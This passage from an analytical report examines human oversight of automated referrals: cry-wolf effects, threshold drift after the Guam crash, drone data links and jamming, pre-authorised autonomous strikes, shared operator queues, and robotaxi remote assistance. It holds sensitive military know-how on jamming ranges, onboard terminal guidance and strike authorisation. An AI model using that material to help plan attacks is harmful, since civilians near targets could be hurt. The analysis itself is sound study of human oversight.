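Other results suggest that misses can damage trust just as much. Schuler reports that when Gérard and Manzey (2010) reduced the share of true alarms from 90% to 70%, participants followed alarms without checking about 25% less often. Reducing how often silence was correct from 98% to 93%, a much smaller drop, had about the same effect on how often participants trusted silence. Dixon and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that false alarms can harm more than just how people respond to alarms, but with eight people per group, it can't show which error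 is worse in general.

### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon reviewed 16 studies in 2007 and concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is more likely to harm performance than improve it. They scored each of 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better with the aid, significantly worse, or neither. The line they fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77. This threshold is unrelated to the 70% limit on how busy an operator should be.

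For the Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis with a better measure. Significance depends heavily on the number of participants, so they used effect size, which is the difference between average scores with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

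This line crosses zero at 0.65, but the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explains only 24% of the variation. Two of the 12 studies found that aids did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks, and one is the published version of the gauge experiment. Without these two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

A further problem is what counts as reliability:

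reliability = (true alarms + correct silences) / all cases

The software in the running example correctly refers the weapons and leaves 95% of harmless objects alone, so its reliability is about 95%. It easily passes the 70% test, even though 99% of its referrals are false. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty assessing software that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts. The software's reliability was above the upper end of their interval when they counted many harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the lower end when they counted none.

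They found no reliable link between performance and the share of alarms that were true. In one baggage-screening experiment, volunteers did better with an aid even though only 47% of its alarms were true. But screening bags was their only task, while participants in the two studies that found harm had several tasks at once, as drone supervisors do. The 70% figure is therefore a reason to test a mediocre aid against no aid, but designers can't use it to decide how many false referrals are too many.

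### Controllers who kept responding

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect among working US air traffic controllers in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They analysed radar records for 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version covering nearly the same number of alerts from five facilities, also found no link between false alerts and aircraft getting too close to each other.

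This is less reassuring for drone operators than for controllers. Controllers watch the traffic and can see a conflict developing, so the alert is a backup, but someone responsible for 50 drones sees most trucks only if the software refers them. The comparison also covers only five facilities, all with far fewer false alerts than the running example.

Unanswered alerts are common in air traffic control and often harmless. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA report, most of the alerts examined got no response, and many were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres handling cruising traffic were nuisances. A low response rate therefore doesn't prove that controllers are ignoring real danger. Testing that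 requires examining responses to true alerts separately.

A West African air traffic control system came much closer to one real case in 100. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of operation, of which three experienced controllers judged 313 false. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 38% said the alerts reduced their situation awareness. Twenty-seven percent said they simply inhibited the alarms, while the rest analysed them first. No incident occurred, and controllers had other, more accurate warnings. But the system averaged less than one alert a day, compared with one a minute for the drone operator.

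Hospitals have a similar problem with patient monitors, and Wickens and colleagues note that health care research had linked false alarms to cry-wolf behaviour. Drone operators, like nurses, can miss a real emergency after a long series of false ones. But a nurse can usually go back to the same patient, while a truck may be gone by the time the operator takes a second look. The consequences of believing a false alarm differ even more, because a nurse usually discovers the mistake at the bedside, while an operator who wrongly confirms a target may set off a strike. Evidence about ignored hospital alarms can't show how often that would happen.

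### How thresholds drift

False referrals also give staff a reason to change what the system refers. Suppose the operator's unit stops referrals of pickup trucks with covered loads. These make up half of the 60 referrals an hour but only a fifth of the real cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals per hour | 60 | 30 |
| Mean total delay | 60 s | 40 s |
| Share of referrals that are real | 1% | 1.6% |
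| Weapons the software no longer refers | None | About one every eight hours |

The unit can easily measure everything in this table except the missed weapons, because nobody reviews the images that would reveal them. The change therefore looks like a success on the available figures. Because the operator is now busy only a quarter of the time, a commander may add platforms. At 100 platforms, referrals are back to 60 an hour, and staff have the same reason to mute another category. Each step may look sensible by itself, but together they can remove much of the human review without anyone deciding to do so.

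Staff in Guam disabled most of a low-altitude warning system for two and a half years to stop numerous nuisance alarms. The system alerted controllers when an aircraft descended, or was about to descend, below a safe height. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that staff restricted the warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles away. The ring covered less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles and didn't include the airport. The NTSB investigated after Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from the airport on 6 August 1997.

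Guam staff, the regional office and a technical centre reportedly agreed to inhibit the warnings as a temporary measure, but no document records the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995. In July 1995, an inspection report noted that the warnings were inhibited, but they stayed off. A new version of the software kept the same setting in April 1996. The system gave no warning before the crash.

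The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) lists the crew's errors as the probable cause and the FAA's inhibition of the warnings as a contributing factor. The investigation also found that the FAA's quality assurance for the system was inadequate (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022).

The Guam change was a formal edit to a setting, which investigators could later find. Informal changes leave the settings untouched. At some US facilities, controllers put cardboard over the warning speakers to quieten false alarms, according to News On 6's *Low-level radar system faulted in fatal crashes* (1999), an Associated Press story about a USA Today report. The West African controllers who inhibited alarms without analysing them did something similar, one alarm at a time.

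Drone operators could informally change the referral threshold through habit. If they glance at and dismiss every truck that scores below 0.7, the working threshold is 0.7, even though the software still refers everything above 0.2. A check of the settings would not reveal the change. Software that learns from operators' answers could then make the change formal without anyone approving it.

### What the remedies achieve

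Designers often propose graded alarms, which indicate how certain the software is, but their measured benefits are modest. In a 1988 experiment that Schuler describes, six students did about 8,000 trials, and four-level alarms beat simple ones only when the students' other task was hard. In a 2017 radar simulation with possible enemy submarines, graded alarms changed where people looked and how readily they responded, but didn't make them better at telling targets from other objects. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested a fairly accurate aid that gave its certainty with each judgement. People used it so poorly that they performed far less efficiently than pairs of people working together.

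Telling operators how often alarms are true may help more. In a combat identification experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009), participants relied on the aid more appropriately when they had this information. How the figures are presented also matters. In a 1998 study cited by Schuler, 48 physicians had to work out how likely a positive test result was to be correct. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of people. Telling operators that "one referral in 100 is real" is therefore probably better than giving them separate figures for detection rate, false-alarm rate and the frequency of weapons.

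Showing operators the evidence has stronger support, since in Manzey's experiments it largely kept people from either following nearly every alarm or ignoring nearly every one. But the evidence has to be quick to read. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study could always see the gauge, and false alarms still slowed them down. For the truck, a cropped image with the suspicious object marked would help more than a minute of video that the operator has to search.

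Adding three planted test cases an hour, each showing a weapon, to the 60 ordinary referrals would make a weapon appear about every 17 minutes instead of every 100, and would raise the mean delay only from 60 seconds to about 63. In 33 hours, the unit could also mark 100 test answers as right or wrong, whereas it may never learn the true answers to the roughly 20 real cases. Seeing weapons more often should encourage operators to check referrals, provided they respond to planted weapons as they do to real ones. They may instead learn to recognise the planted images, and the test would then overstate how well they find real weapons. The software must also prevent a confirmed test case from triggering a strike.

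To find weapons in a muted category, someone has to audit cases the software doesn't refer, because test cases and better displays wouldn't reveal those weapons. Reviewing a random tenth of the covered trucks would take three reviews an hour and uncover a missed weapon about every 83 hours. The earlier plan to sample 1% of everything the software decides alone took about 11 reviews an hour for a similar result. An audit can find more per review by concentrating on categories that staff have recently muted, but it also needs some general sampling to catch informal changes.

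In an audit after the Guam crash, the FAA recertified the warning system at all 193 sites and found one, in Fayetteville, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. It also sent aircraft to test the warnings at 23 sites and found a muted area at Florence, South Carolina, nobody had known about. An equivalent test for drones would be to drive a truck with a dummy weapon through the area and see whether the referral reaches an operator.

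In Guam, three offices reportedly agreed to the threshold change, so requiring approval would not have been enough. The FAA later began developing central oversight of changes to the system. A useful approval would also record the reason for the change, name someone responsible for fixing the cause of the false alarms, and expire. The cause can often be fixed. In West Africa, 82% of the conflict alerts arose because the system showed false or duplicate aircraft positions, and Diack and colleagues recommend better matching of the satellite-based and radar signals. In Guam, the FAA adjusted the settings and restored the warnings 17 days after the crash, with about 18 nuisance alarms a day. If the original approval had lasted only 90 days, the warnings would have come back on in May 1995 unless someone had renewed it.

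## Can the data link carry flagged inputs to a remote reviewer?

Platforms usually send cases to the operator over a shared radio link, which acts as a second queue ahead of the operator's own. The calculations so far have left out this queue by assuming that each case arrives instantly. If the image never arrives, the referral goes unreviewed, even with sensible thresholds and an attentive operator.

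Suppose the 50 platforms in the running example share a link that carries 64 kilobits a second. They refer 60 cases an hour, each with one 200-kilobyte photograph. That is 1,600 kilobits, so each photograph takes 25 seconds to send. The average load is

60 × 1,600 / 3,600 ≈ 27 kilobits a second

The load depends heavily on what each case contains:

| Sent with each case | Time to send | Average load | Share of the link's capacity |
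|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped still, 12.5 kilobytes | 1.6 s | 1.7 kbit/s | 3% |
| Full still, 200 kilobytes | 25 s | 27 kbit/s | 42% |
| Video clip, 10 megabits | 156 s | 167 kbit/s | 260% |

The link can carry full stills, but some have to queue. The earlier formula for random arrivals, with a constant sending time, gives a mean wait of about nine seconds, so a still reaches the operator an average of about 34 seconds after the platform refers it. Adding the operator's 60 seconds brings the mean total delay to roughly 94 seconds. With 90 platforms, the link is in use 75% of the time and a still takes an average of about 63 seconds to reach the operator.

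The link is too slow for video clips. It can deliver only 23 an hour, so the backlog grows by 37 an hour. The operator needs 30 seconds for each clip, and so is busy less than 20% of the time. A commander who looked only at the operator's workload might add platforms, which would make the backlog grow faster.

### What gets cut to fit the link

A clip would have to shrink to about a sixth of its size to load the link no more than stills do. Compression shrinks it by discarding fine detail, which can make a gun barrel unrecognisable. Cropping the clip around a truck, to a quarter of the original width and height, reduces the data to about a sixteenth, but it may cut out the clinic next door or the friendly convoy the truck belongs to.

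Software on the platform can also choose which frames to send. If it sends only the frame with the highest score, the operator will see a harmless truck at the moment it looked most like an armed one. For example, a shadow might raise the score to 0.6 in one frame out of 20, and the operator would see only that frame. Sending a second crop from another angle would add only 1.6 seconds.

Onboard selection works well when the software recognises what it sees. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, reports that onboard target recognition reduces latency and bandwidth use. But a platform refers a case because its software can't reliably identify what the image shows, and the same software is then unreliable at selecting the details the reviewer needs.

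Designers can reduce this problem by sending a crop first and a clip only when the operator asks for one. If the operator requests a clip for one case in ten, the average load is about 18 kilobits a second, which the link can easily carry. However, each clip occupies the link for more than two and a half minutes, so crops would wait an average of nearly half a minute unless short messages could interrupt long ones. A case that needs a clip also joins the operator's queue twice, and the truck may have left before the clip arrives.

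### Latency, gaps and jamming

Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive, even when the message is small. It makes a drone harder to control but doesn't reduce the number of images the link can carry in an hour. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 50 metres in three seconds.

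A three-second delay matters little when the operator is judging a still image, because the case already takes 94 seconds, during which the truck could travel about 1.6 kilometres. Latency matters more if the operator has to control the camera. With three seconds each way, five requests to pan or zoom would add 30 seconds to a review if the operator did nothing else while waiting. With 50 platforms, that would raise the operator's utilization from 0.5 to 1.

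When contact is intermittent, no messages get through for a while, often because a hill or building blocks the signal. If each drone loses contact for ten minutes of every hour, but at different times, a sixth of the cases wait an average of five minutes for the link. That adds 50 seconds to the mean wait across all cases without sending the reviewer a burst of cases.

A ten-minute outage of the shared link is worse, because it holds back ten cases and then releases them together. They contain five minutes of work. New cases keep taking up half the operator's time, so clearing the backlog takes about ten minutes. In general,

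time to clear the backlog = length of outage × utilization / (1 − utilization)

With 90 platforms and a utilization of 0.9, the backlog from the same outage takes 90 minutes to clear. If each case is due within 60 seconds, nearly all the held-back cases have expired when contact returns. Sending nine expired stills would occupy the link for almost four minutes, so the platforms should delete expired stills or replace them with current images.

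Outages can be much longer. In July 2025 an internal software failure cut off Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces rely on, along the whole front. The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications* quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that crews flew combat missions without a video feed. Service returned after almost two and a half hours. If the 50 platforms had kept flying and storing cases, their operator would have needed about another two and a half hours to catch up. Brovdi later reported another failure along the entire front, and service began to return after about an hour, according to Komersant's *Starlink fails again at the frontline*.

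Jamming drowns out the signal with powerful radio noise. Unlike a software failure, jamming is most likely near something the enemy wants to protect. CSIS describes Russian portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, and larger systems that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jamming also frequently disrupts its own drones.

The small jammers leave little time for review. CSIS says software in combat recognises targets from an average of one kilometre away. A drone flying towards its target at 20 metres a second would reach the edge of a 300-metre jammed zone around the target 35 seconds after recognising it. The mean total delay is 94 seconds, so the reviewer's answer would usually come too late unless the drone circled outside the zone.

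### Fibre, relays and mesh radio

Russia and Ukraine have both avoided jamming by connecting drones to their pilots with optical fibre, which unwinds from a spool in flight. The cable carries video and commands without radio interference (U.S. Army, *Fiber Optic Drones*). These drones first appeared in large numbers in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 (Sutea, 2026, *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*). The founder of Frontelligence Insight, a Ukrainian analysis group, estimated that fibre-optic models made up 60% of Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors (Euromaidan Press, *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*).

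A fibre-optic cable gives a reviewer clear live video all the way to the target, so most cropping and compression is unnecessary. But *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the cable can tangle in branches or snap, including when a car or animal passes. It is also too short for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. The cable helps a pilot keep control of one drone, but it doesn't give an operator supervising 50 drones more time to look at each one.

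Relays extend radio contact by passing messages over or around an obstacle, but they can also use up the bandwidth. If every step uses the same 64-kilobit channel, adding one relay means sending each still image twice, which raises the average load from 27 to 53 kilobits a second. A second relay raises it to 80, more than the channel can carry. Using a separate frequency for each step avoids this but requires more radio equipment and spectrum.

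In a mesh network, each radio can relay for the others, so messages may have several routes. After Starlink cut off Russia's smuggled and stolen terminals in February 2026, Russia moved faster to put mesh radios in its long-range attack drones. Jamming the only drone within range of the operator would isolate all the others, so Euromaidan Press's claim that an enemy has to jam every drone in such a network seems too strong.

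In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a report for the French research institute Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They interviewed soldiers and developers and describe unreliable communication as the main constraint on Ukraine's ground robots. Developers have tried mesh networks, relay drones and Starlink, but the enemy easily detects relay drones, and Starlink can lose its connection under trees. Most of the robots still depend on manual or semi-autonomous control within line of sight. According to a developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, some can now cross short stretches without a link before the operator resumes control.

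### Finishing an attack without the link

With onboard terminal guidance, a person makes the targeting decision before the link fails. In one widely used system, VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target and locks the drone onto it. Software then steers the final approach, though the pilot can make small corrections while the link still works. If jamming starts before the lock, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area.

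The simplest systems track a patch of contrast in the image, while more advanced ones use trained software to recognise types of object. Long-range drones can navigate without satellites by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored images, according to a Ukrainian ministry account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). None of this requires transmitting images, so the software can work at full image quality even when the radio channel is jammed.

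Claims about how much the guidance helps come mostly from the people who make or use the systems. CSIS reports that success rates rise from around 10–20% to 70–80%. But CSIS's interviewees put highly skilled pilots at 30–50% without the guidance, so those pilots' success rate would come closer to doubling. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) notes that a similar claim, of a rise from 20% to 80%, rests on preliminary data from one brigade. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly.

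A hit rate also doesn't show whether the pilot chose the right target. Kostiuk and colleagues found that people in Ukraine still control lethal decisions and that most AI at the front does narrow jobs such as guidance and tracking. Russian developers similarly say their Tyuvik attack drone strikes autonomously after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In such systems a person still reviews the target, but may be unable to reverse the decision. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that locks on from 300 metres away leaves 15 seconds before impact, or 50 seconds if it locks on from a kilometre away. In 50 seconds, a truck moving at 60 km/h could travel more than 800 metres, perhaps into a crowd.

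### The ministry's account of group control

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) described a system that saves the operator's time by a similar division of labour. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for a group of drones so that they don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. They all appear on a single control screen, where the operator can switch between them with one click. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes.

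The ministry says that a battalion called the Da Vinci Wolves doubled its cargo deliveries within a month by using the system. It doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made, how many drones there were per operator, or how many drones failed to arrive. Without those figures, extra drones or better weather could explain some of the increase. The account also covers only cargo flights, so it provides no evidence about judging targets.

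Jammers can attack the drones' control link, although the ministry claims that flying without GPS makes the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. According to the same account, "secure communications" keep the drones on course. Manual control in the final minutes also needs that link, often close to the front, where jamming is probably worst.

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses a comparable arrangement for strikes. Planning software assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the attack. Previously, each bomber needed its own pilot for the whole trip, and a target may be more than 25 minutes' flight away. If each attack takes three minutes and all five bombers arrive together, the last one waits 12 minutes near the enemy. Launching them three minutes apart removes the wait, and only one drone at a time needs to send full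 video. This account relies on the unit's own claims, but the saving is plausible because most of the flight needs no human judgement.

### Deciding before contact is lost

Jamming prevents human review in the most hostile places, and a force that insists on live approval may have to forgo many attacks there. This pushes designers towards onboard decisions, but it doesn't make those decisions more accurate. With the costs assumed earlier, a truck that scores 0.6 still isn't worth striking, even if no reviewer can respond.

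A commander can instead grant authority before launch. If the commander approves one identified target, such as an ammunition depot at known coordinates, the software has little left to decide, though people may have moved into the building since it was last photographed. The software has far more to decide if the commander approves any target of a certain type. CSIS describes a system whose maker says it can find and attack targets within a preset zone without communications. Its software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, so the mission settings have to specify which of these it may attack.

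Limits on time and area reduce the number of decisions a broad permission covers. Suppose 20 civilian vehicles an hour enter the zone and the software mistakes one in 100 for a target. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 3% under a ten-minute permission and about 33% under a two-hour one. If traffic is spread evenly, doubling the area has about the same effect as doubling the time. These limits don't make any individual decision more accurate, and a ten-minute permission gives little protection if a column of refugees enters the zone during that time.

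The permission should also expire without an order from the operator. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions on autonomous weapons, but a jammed drone can't receive the command. An onboard timer still works, and so does a stored boundary if the drone can establish its position. If it navigates by matching camera images to a map, fog or snow could make the boundary unreliable.

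Returning when the link fails is the safest option for people near the target, because the drone makes no attack that nobody has reviewed. But one cheap jammer can then protect everything around it. If the jammed zone is small, the drone may only need to fly back a few hundred metres to restore contact and send the case. That won't work when the jamming covers a whole sector, and a small attack drone may not have enough battery left to return home. The maker of a drone described in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* says the drone can either go home or continue through the jamming until it recovers its satellite navigation signal.

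A reconnaissance drone that loses its link can reasonably return or continue, because it can store what it sees. An operator who gets the memory card an hour later can examine the full 10-megabit clip that the radio link couldn't carry. An hour is too late to stop a moving truck, but it may be soon enough to identify an artillery position or decide where to search next. For an armed drone, a commander could allow the software to complete an attack that a person approved seconds earlier, but require it to turn back if it loses that target. The Department of Defense's 2012 rule for lost links set the same limit by barring such weapons from selecting new targets.

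## Does a shared queue across several operators help?

Without pooling, the referrals held up by a data link outage all go to one operator when the link comes back, even if a colleague is idle. Pooling avoids this by sending referrals from several groups of platforms to one queue shared by several operators.

### How much time pooling saves

Suppose four operators each supervise 90 platforms and keep separate queues. Each operator is busy 90% of the time, and a case waits an average of 270 seconds before its review begins. All four are busy at once only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The rest of the time, at least one operator is idle while the others have an average of nine cases each.

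With a shared queue, a case waits only when everyone is busy, and the team then finishes a review every 7.5 seconds on average instead of every 30. The mean wait is

wait = C × S / (m × (1 − ρ))

where m is the number of operators, S the mean review time, ρ the utilization and C the chance that a new case finds all the operators busy. For one operator, C equals ρ. For larger teams, it comes from a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges:

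C = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)!

B = (a^m / m!) / (1 − ρ)

Here a is m × ρ, the average number of busy operators. For the four operators, a is 3.6, A is 18.9 and B is 70.0, so C is 0.79. The mean wait is therefore 0.79 × 30 / 0.4, or about 59 seconds. Pooling lowers the share of cases that wait more than a minute from 74% to 35%. With 50 platforms per operator, it cuts the mean wait from 30 seconds to less than 3 seconds, and the share waiting more than a minute from 18% to 0.3%.

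Pooling shortens waits but doesn't add capacity, since four operators can still finish only 480 reviews an hour. If a commander used the shorter waits as room to add platforms, the waits would quickly grow again. At 97 platforms per operator, the mean wait is back up to 234 seconds.

### What coordination costs

These figures assume that operators review cases from unfamiliar platforms as fast as cases from their own. An operator who has watched one valley all morning may know that the white truck with pipes in its bed belongs to a plumber. A colleague who has been watching another valley has to look more closely and check the map. If the lack of local context lengthens every review, the shared queue loses its advantage surprisingly fast:

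| Extra time per review | Utilization | Mean wait in the shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59 s |
| 5% | 94.5% | 126 s |
| 8% | 97.2% | 272 s |
| 10% | 99% | 807 s |

The break-even point is just under 8%, or about 2.4 seconds on a 30-second review. Beyond about 11%, cases arrive faster than the team can finish them. The 10% row somewhat overstates the wait, because about one case in four would still reach the operator who knows the platform. If only the other three in four take 10% longer, the mean wait is about 230 seconds, still not much better than 270.

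A team with more free time can absorb much more coordination time. With 50 platforms per operator, the shared queue gives a slightly shorter total delay even if every review takes 40% longer. Pooling saves the most time in a busy team, but a small increase in review time can cancel the benefit there.

Duplicated work has much the same effect as slower reviews. If two operators open the same case one time in ten, the team does 10% more reviews and utilization again reaches 99%. The opposite problem is diffused responsibility, in which everyone leaves a difficult case for someone else, perhaps because supervisors count reviews per hour. Software can prevent both problems by assigning each case to a named operator.

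Handovers are harder to avoid. When an operator asks for a video clip, the case may come back to a colleague, who has to start again. Sending it back to the original operator preserves what that person learned, but the case then has to wait until that operator is free. *Direct and Indirect Communication* (2021), a study of people sharing control of robots, lists ineffective cooperation, unbalanced workloads and unequal awareness among the problems that extra operators bring.

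### Differences in skill and shared bursts

If only some operators can judge certain cases, the shared queue splits into several smaller ones. Suppose two of the four operators can judge possible weapons and the other two can judge only blocked roads, with half the cases of each kind. Each pair then has its own queue, and the mean wait rises from 59 seconds to 128. Training everyone for every kind of case would restore the single queue, but people who rarely see weapons may judge them slowly or badly.

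The benefit also depends on operators being busy at different times. If 20 platforms in one group flag the same smoke and the other three operators are free, pooling cuts the longest wait from 570 seconds to 120. If a sandstorm covers the whole area and 20 platforms in every group flag it at once, the last of the 80 cases waits 570 seconds with or without a shared queue.

As a compromise, each operator can keep one group of platforms and take cases from other groups only when idle. No case then waits while someone is free, and operators still mostly work on platforms they know. The arrangement needs software to keep two people from opening the same case, and an operator who helps another group still starts with little context.

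### What happened when people shared robots

A second operator doesn't necessarily double the output. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested 48 people at Brigham Young University, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. They spent 20 minutes searching a simulated site for explosives. The easier version gave them six bomb-sniffing robots, and the harder one added eight mine-sweepers. Each pair shared the same number of robots as a person working alone.

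Pairs found an average of 7.1 bombs in the easier version, compared with 5 for people working alone, and 30.5 mines in the harder version, compared with 28. Whetten and colleagues give two reasons, task saturation and task diffusion. In task saturation, adding robots no longer improves the result, as when six robots search only five buildings. In task diffusion, the remaining work becomes harder and less important. Most mines were near building entrances, and once a team had cleared those, it had to look for the few scattered elsewhere.

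The pairs did have time to spare. In the harder version, each member answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone (p = 0.042), and reported less time pressure. Many pairs divided the work, with one person taking most of the mines. Pairs whose members differed more in how many mine-sweepers they ran found more mines (a correlation of 0.89). But the difference can be large only if one member ran many mine-sweepers, so the correlation may partly reflect effort rather than specialisation.

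Operators could also send the same robot opposing commands, and it followed the latest one. Nine of the 16 pairs were married couples and the rest were friends, so strangers might have coordinated less well. Because every pair shared all its robots, the experiment can't show whether dividing them into two separate groups, one for each operator, would have worked better.

Some of the researchers behind the rescue-robot alarm experiments made that comparison in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009). Two operators supervised 24 robots, either taking 12 each or sharing all 24 in a "call center" arrangement. Operators with their own robots did marginally better. They searched a larger area but found no more victims.

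Later papers compared the same two arrangements, with operators either setting the robots' routes by hand or leaving this to software. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) called the results for sharing "equivocal", but *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) reported an advantage for teams that shared authority. Some sharing teams divided the robots between themselves anyway, while in others one operator took charge and the other assisted. Automatic route planning improved performance more clearly, although *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) suggests that it may weaken situation awareness.

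The queue formula predicts a much clearer benefit. With two operators at 90% utilization, sharing should cut the mean wait from 270 seconds to 128. One likely reason for the difference is that pooling works by using idle time, and people in these experiments had little because they were already at or over their limit with 12 robots. The experiments also measured area searched and victims found, which depend on much more than how long a robot waits.

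Sharing can make the work feel easier without making the team more productive. In *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli (2012) tested 48 people in pairs. Pairs who shared their robots reported lower workload than pairs in which each person had a sector, but they communicated more. Pairs with sectors spent more effort steering robots directly. *Modeling teamwork in supervisory control of multiple robots* also compared these two arrangements, and found that a simulation of the team became significantly more accurate when it included "backup", or operators helping one another. A planner who leaves this help out of a model could misjudge both arrangements.

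### The hospital that got faster with separate queues

The best evidence that pooling can slow people down comes from a hospital emergency department. In *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013) used patient records from 2007 to 2010 to compare a shared queue with a separate patient list for each doctor. They compared changes over time with those in a control group. Separate queues were associated with a 17% shorter average stay and a 9% shorter average wait.

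A likely explanation is that doctors with their own patients have a reason to avoid delays, for example by chasing a test result before the next patient needs the bed. With a shared queue, a doctor who finishes early gets another patient sooner. The same incentive could affect drone operators. If sharing slows them by even 8%, the break-even calculation predicts no benefit from pooling at 90% utilization.

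But a hospital stay includes tests, treatment and waiting for a bed, and a doctor can speed up many of these steps. An operator who answers one question about a truck has far less to manage. The 17% figure therefore doesn't transfer to 30-second reviews, though the hospital result is a good reason to measure review times before and after pooling.

### Robotaxis and their remote agents

Robotaxi companies use shared queues every day. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some vehicles are always parked or charging. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If each ride produced one request and each request took 30 seconds, agents would be busy 28% of the time.

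The rate at which driverless vehicles request help is not public. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff, and all seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo also treated its official ratio of vehicles to agents as confidential, although its letter included the number of agents and the size of the fleet. The other six companies did not give a ratio.

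The companies did describe how the work reaches people. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a driverless truck requests advice in situations such as an unusual road closure. If no one answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a "work assignment pool". Software assigns each request to a free agent certified for that type of question, who returns to the pool afterwards. Agents work at four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if one site fails, the software sends its work to the others. Only agents in the United States handle collisions and other complex events, so in practice the pool is divided into smaller ones.

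Waymo's agents answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including their review, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. A count of requests would therefore overstate the human work. Stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, after the company improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Motional didn't disclose whether the total number of interactions fell.

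Zoox's letter says the company monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Most military teams lack this safeguard. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect only when software assigns them a request. Unlike operators at the other companies, they may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, which would keep them busy much longer than giving a quick answer.

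The companies that disclosed their average one-way latency reported figures from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. An extra tenth of a second each way matters little if the car is stationary and waiting for an available agent, though Markey's report treats the variation as a serious risk.

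Local knowledge may matter more. The report cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The incident shows that a car's ability to reject bad advice doesn't always prevent an error. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not an American one, but the report doesn't establish where this agent worked or why the mistake happened.

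### When San Francisco's traffic lights went dark

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

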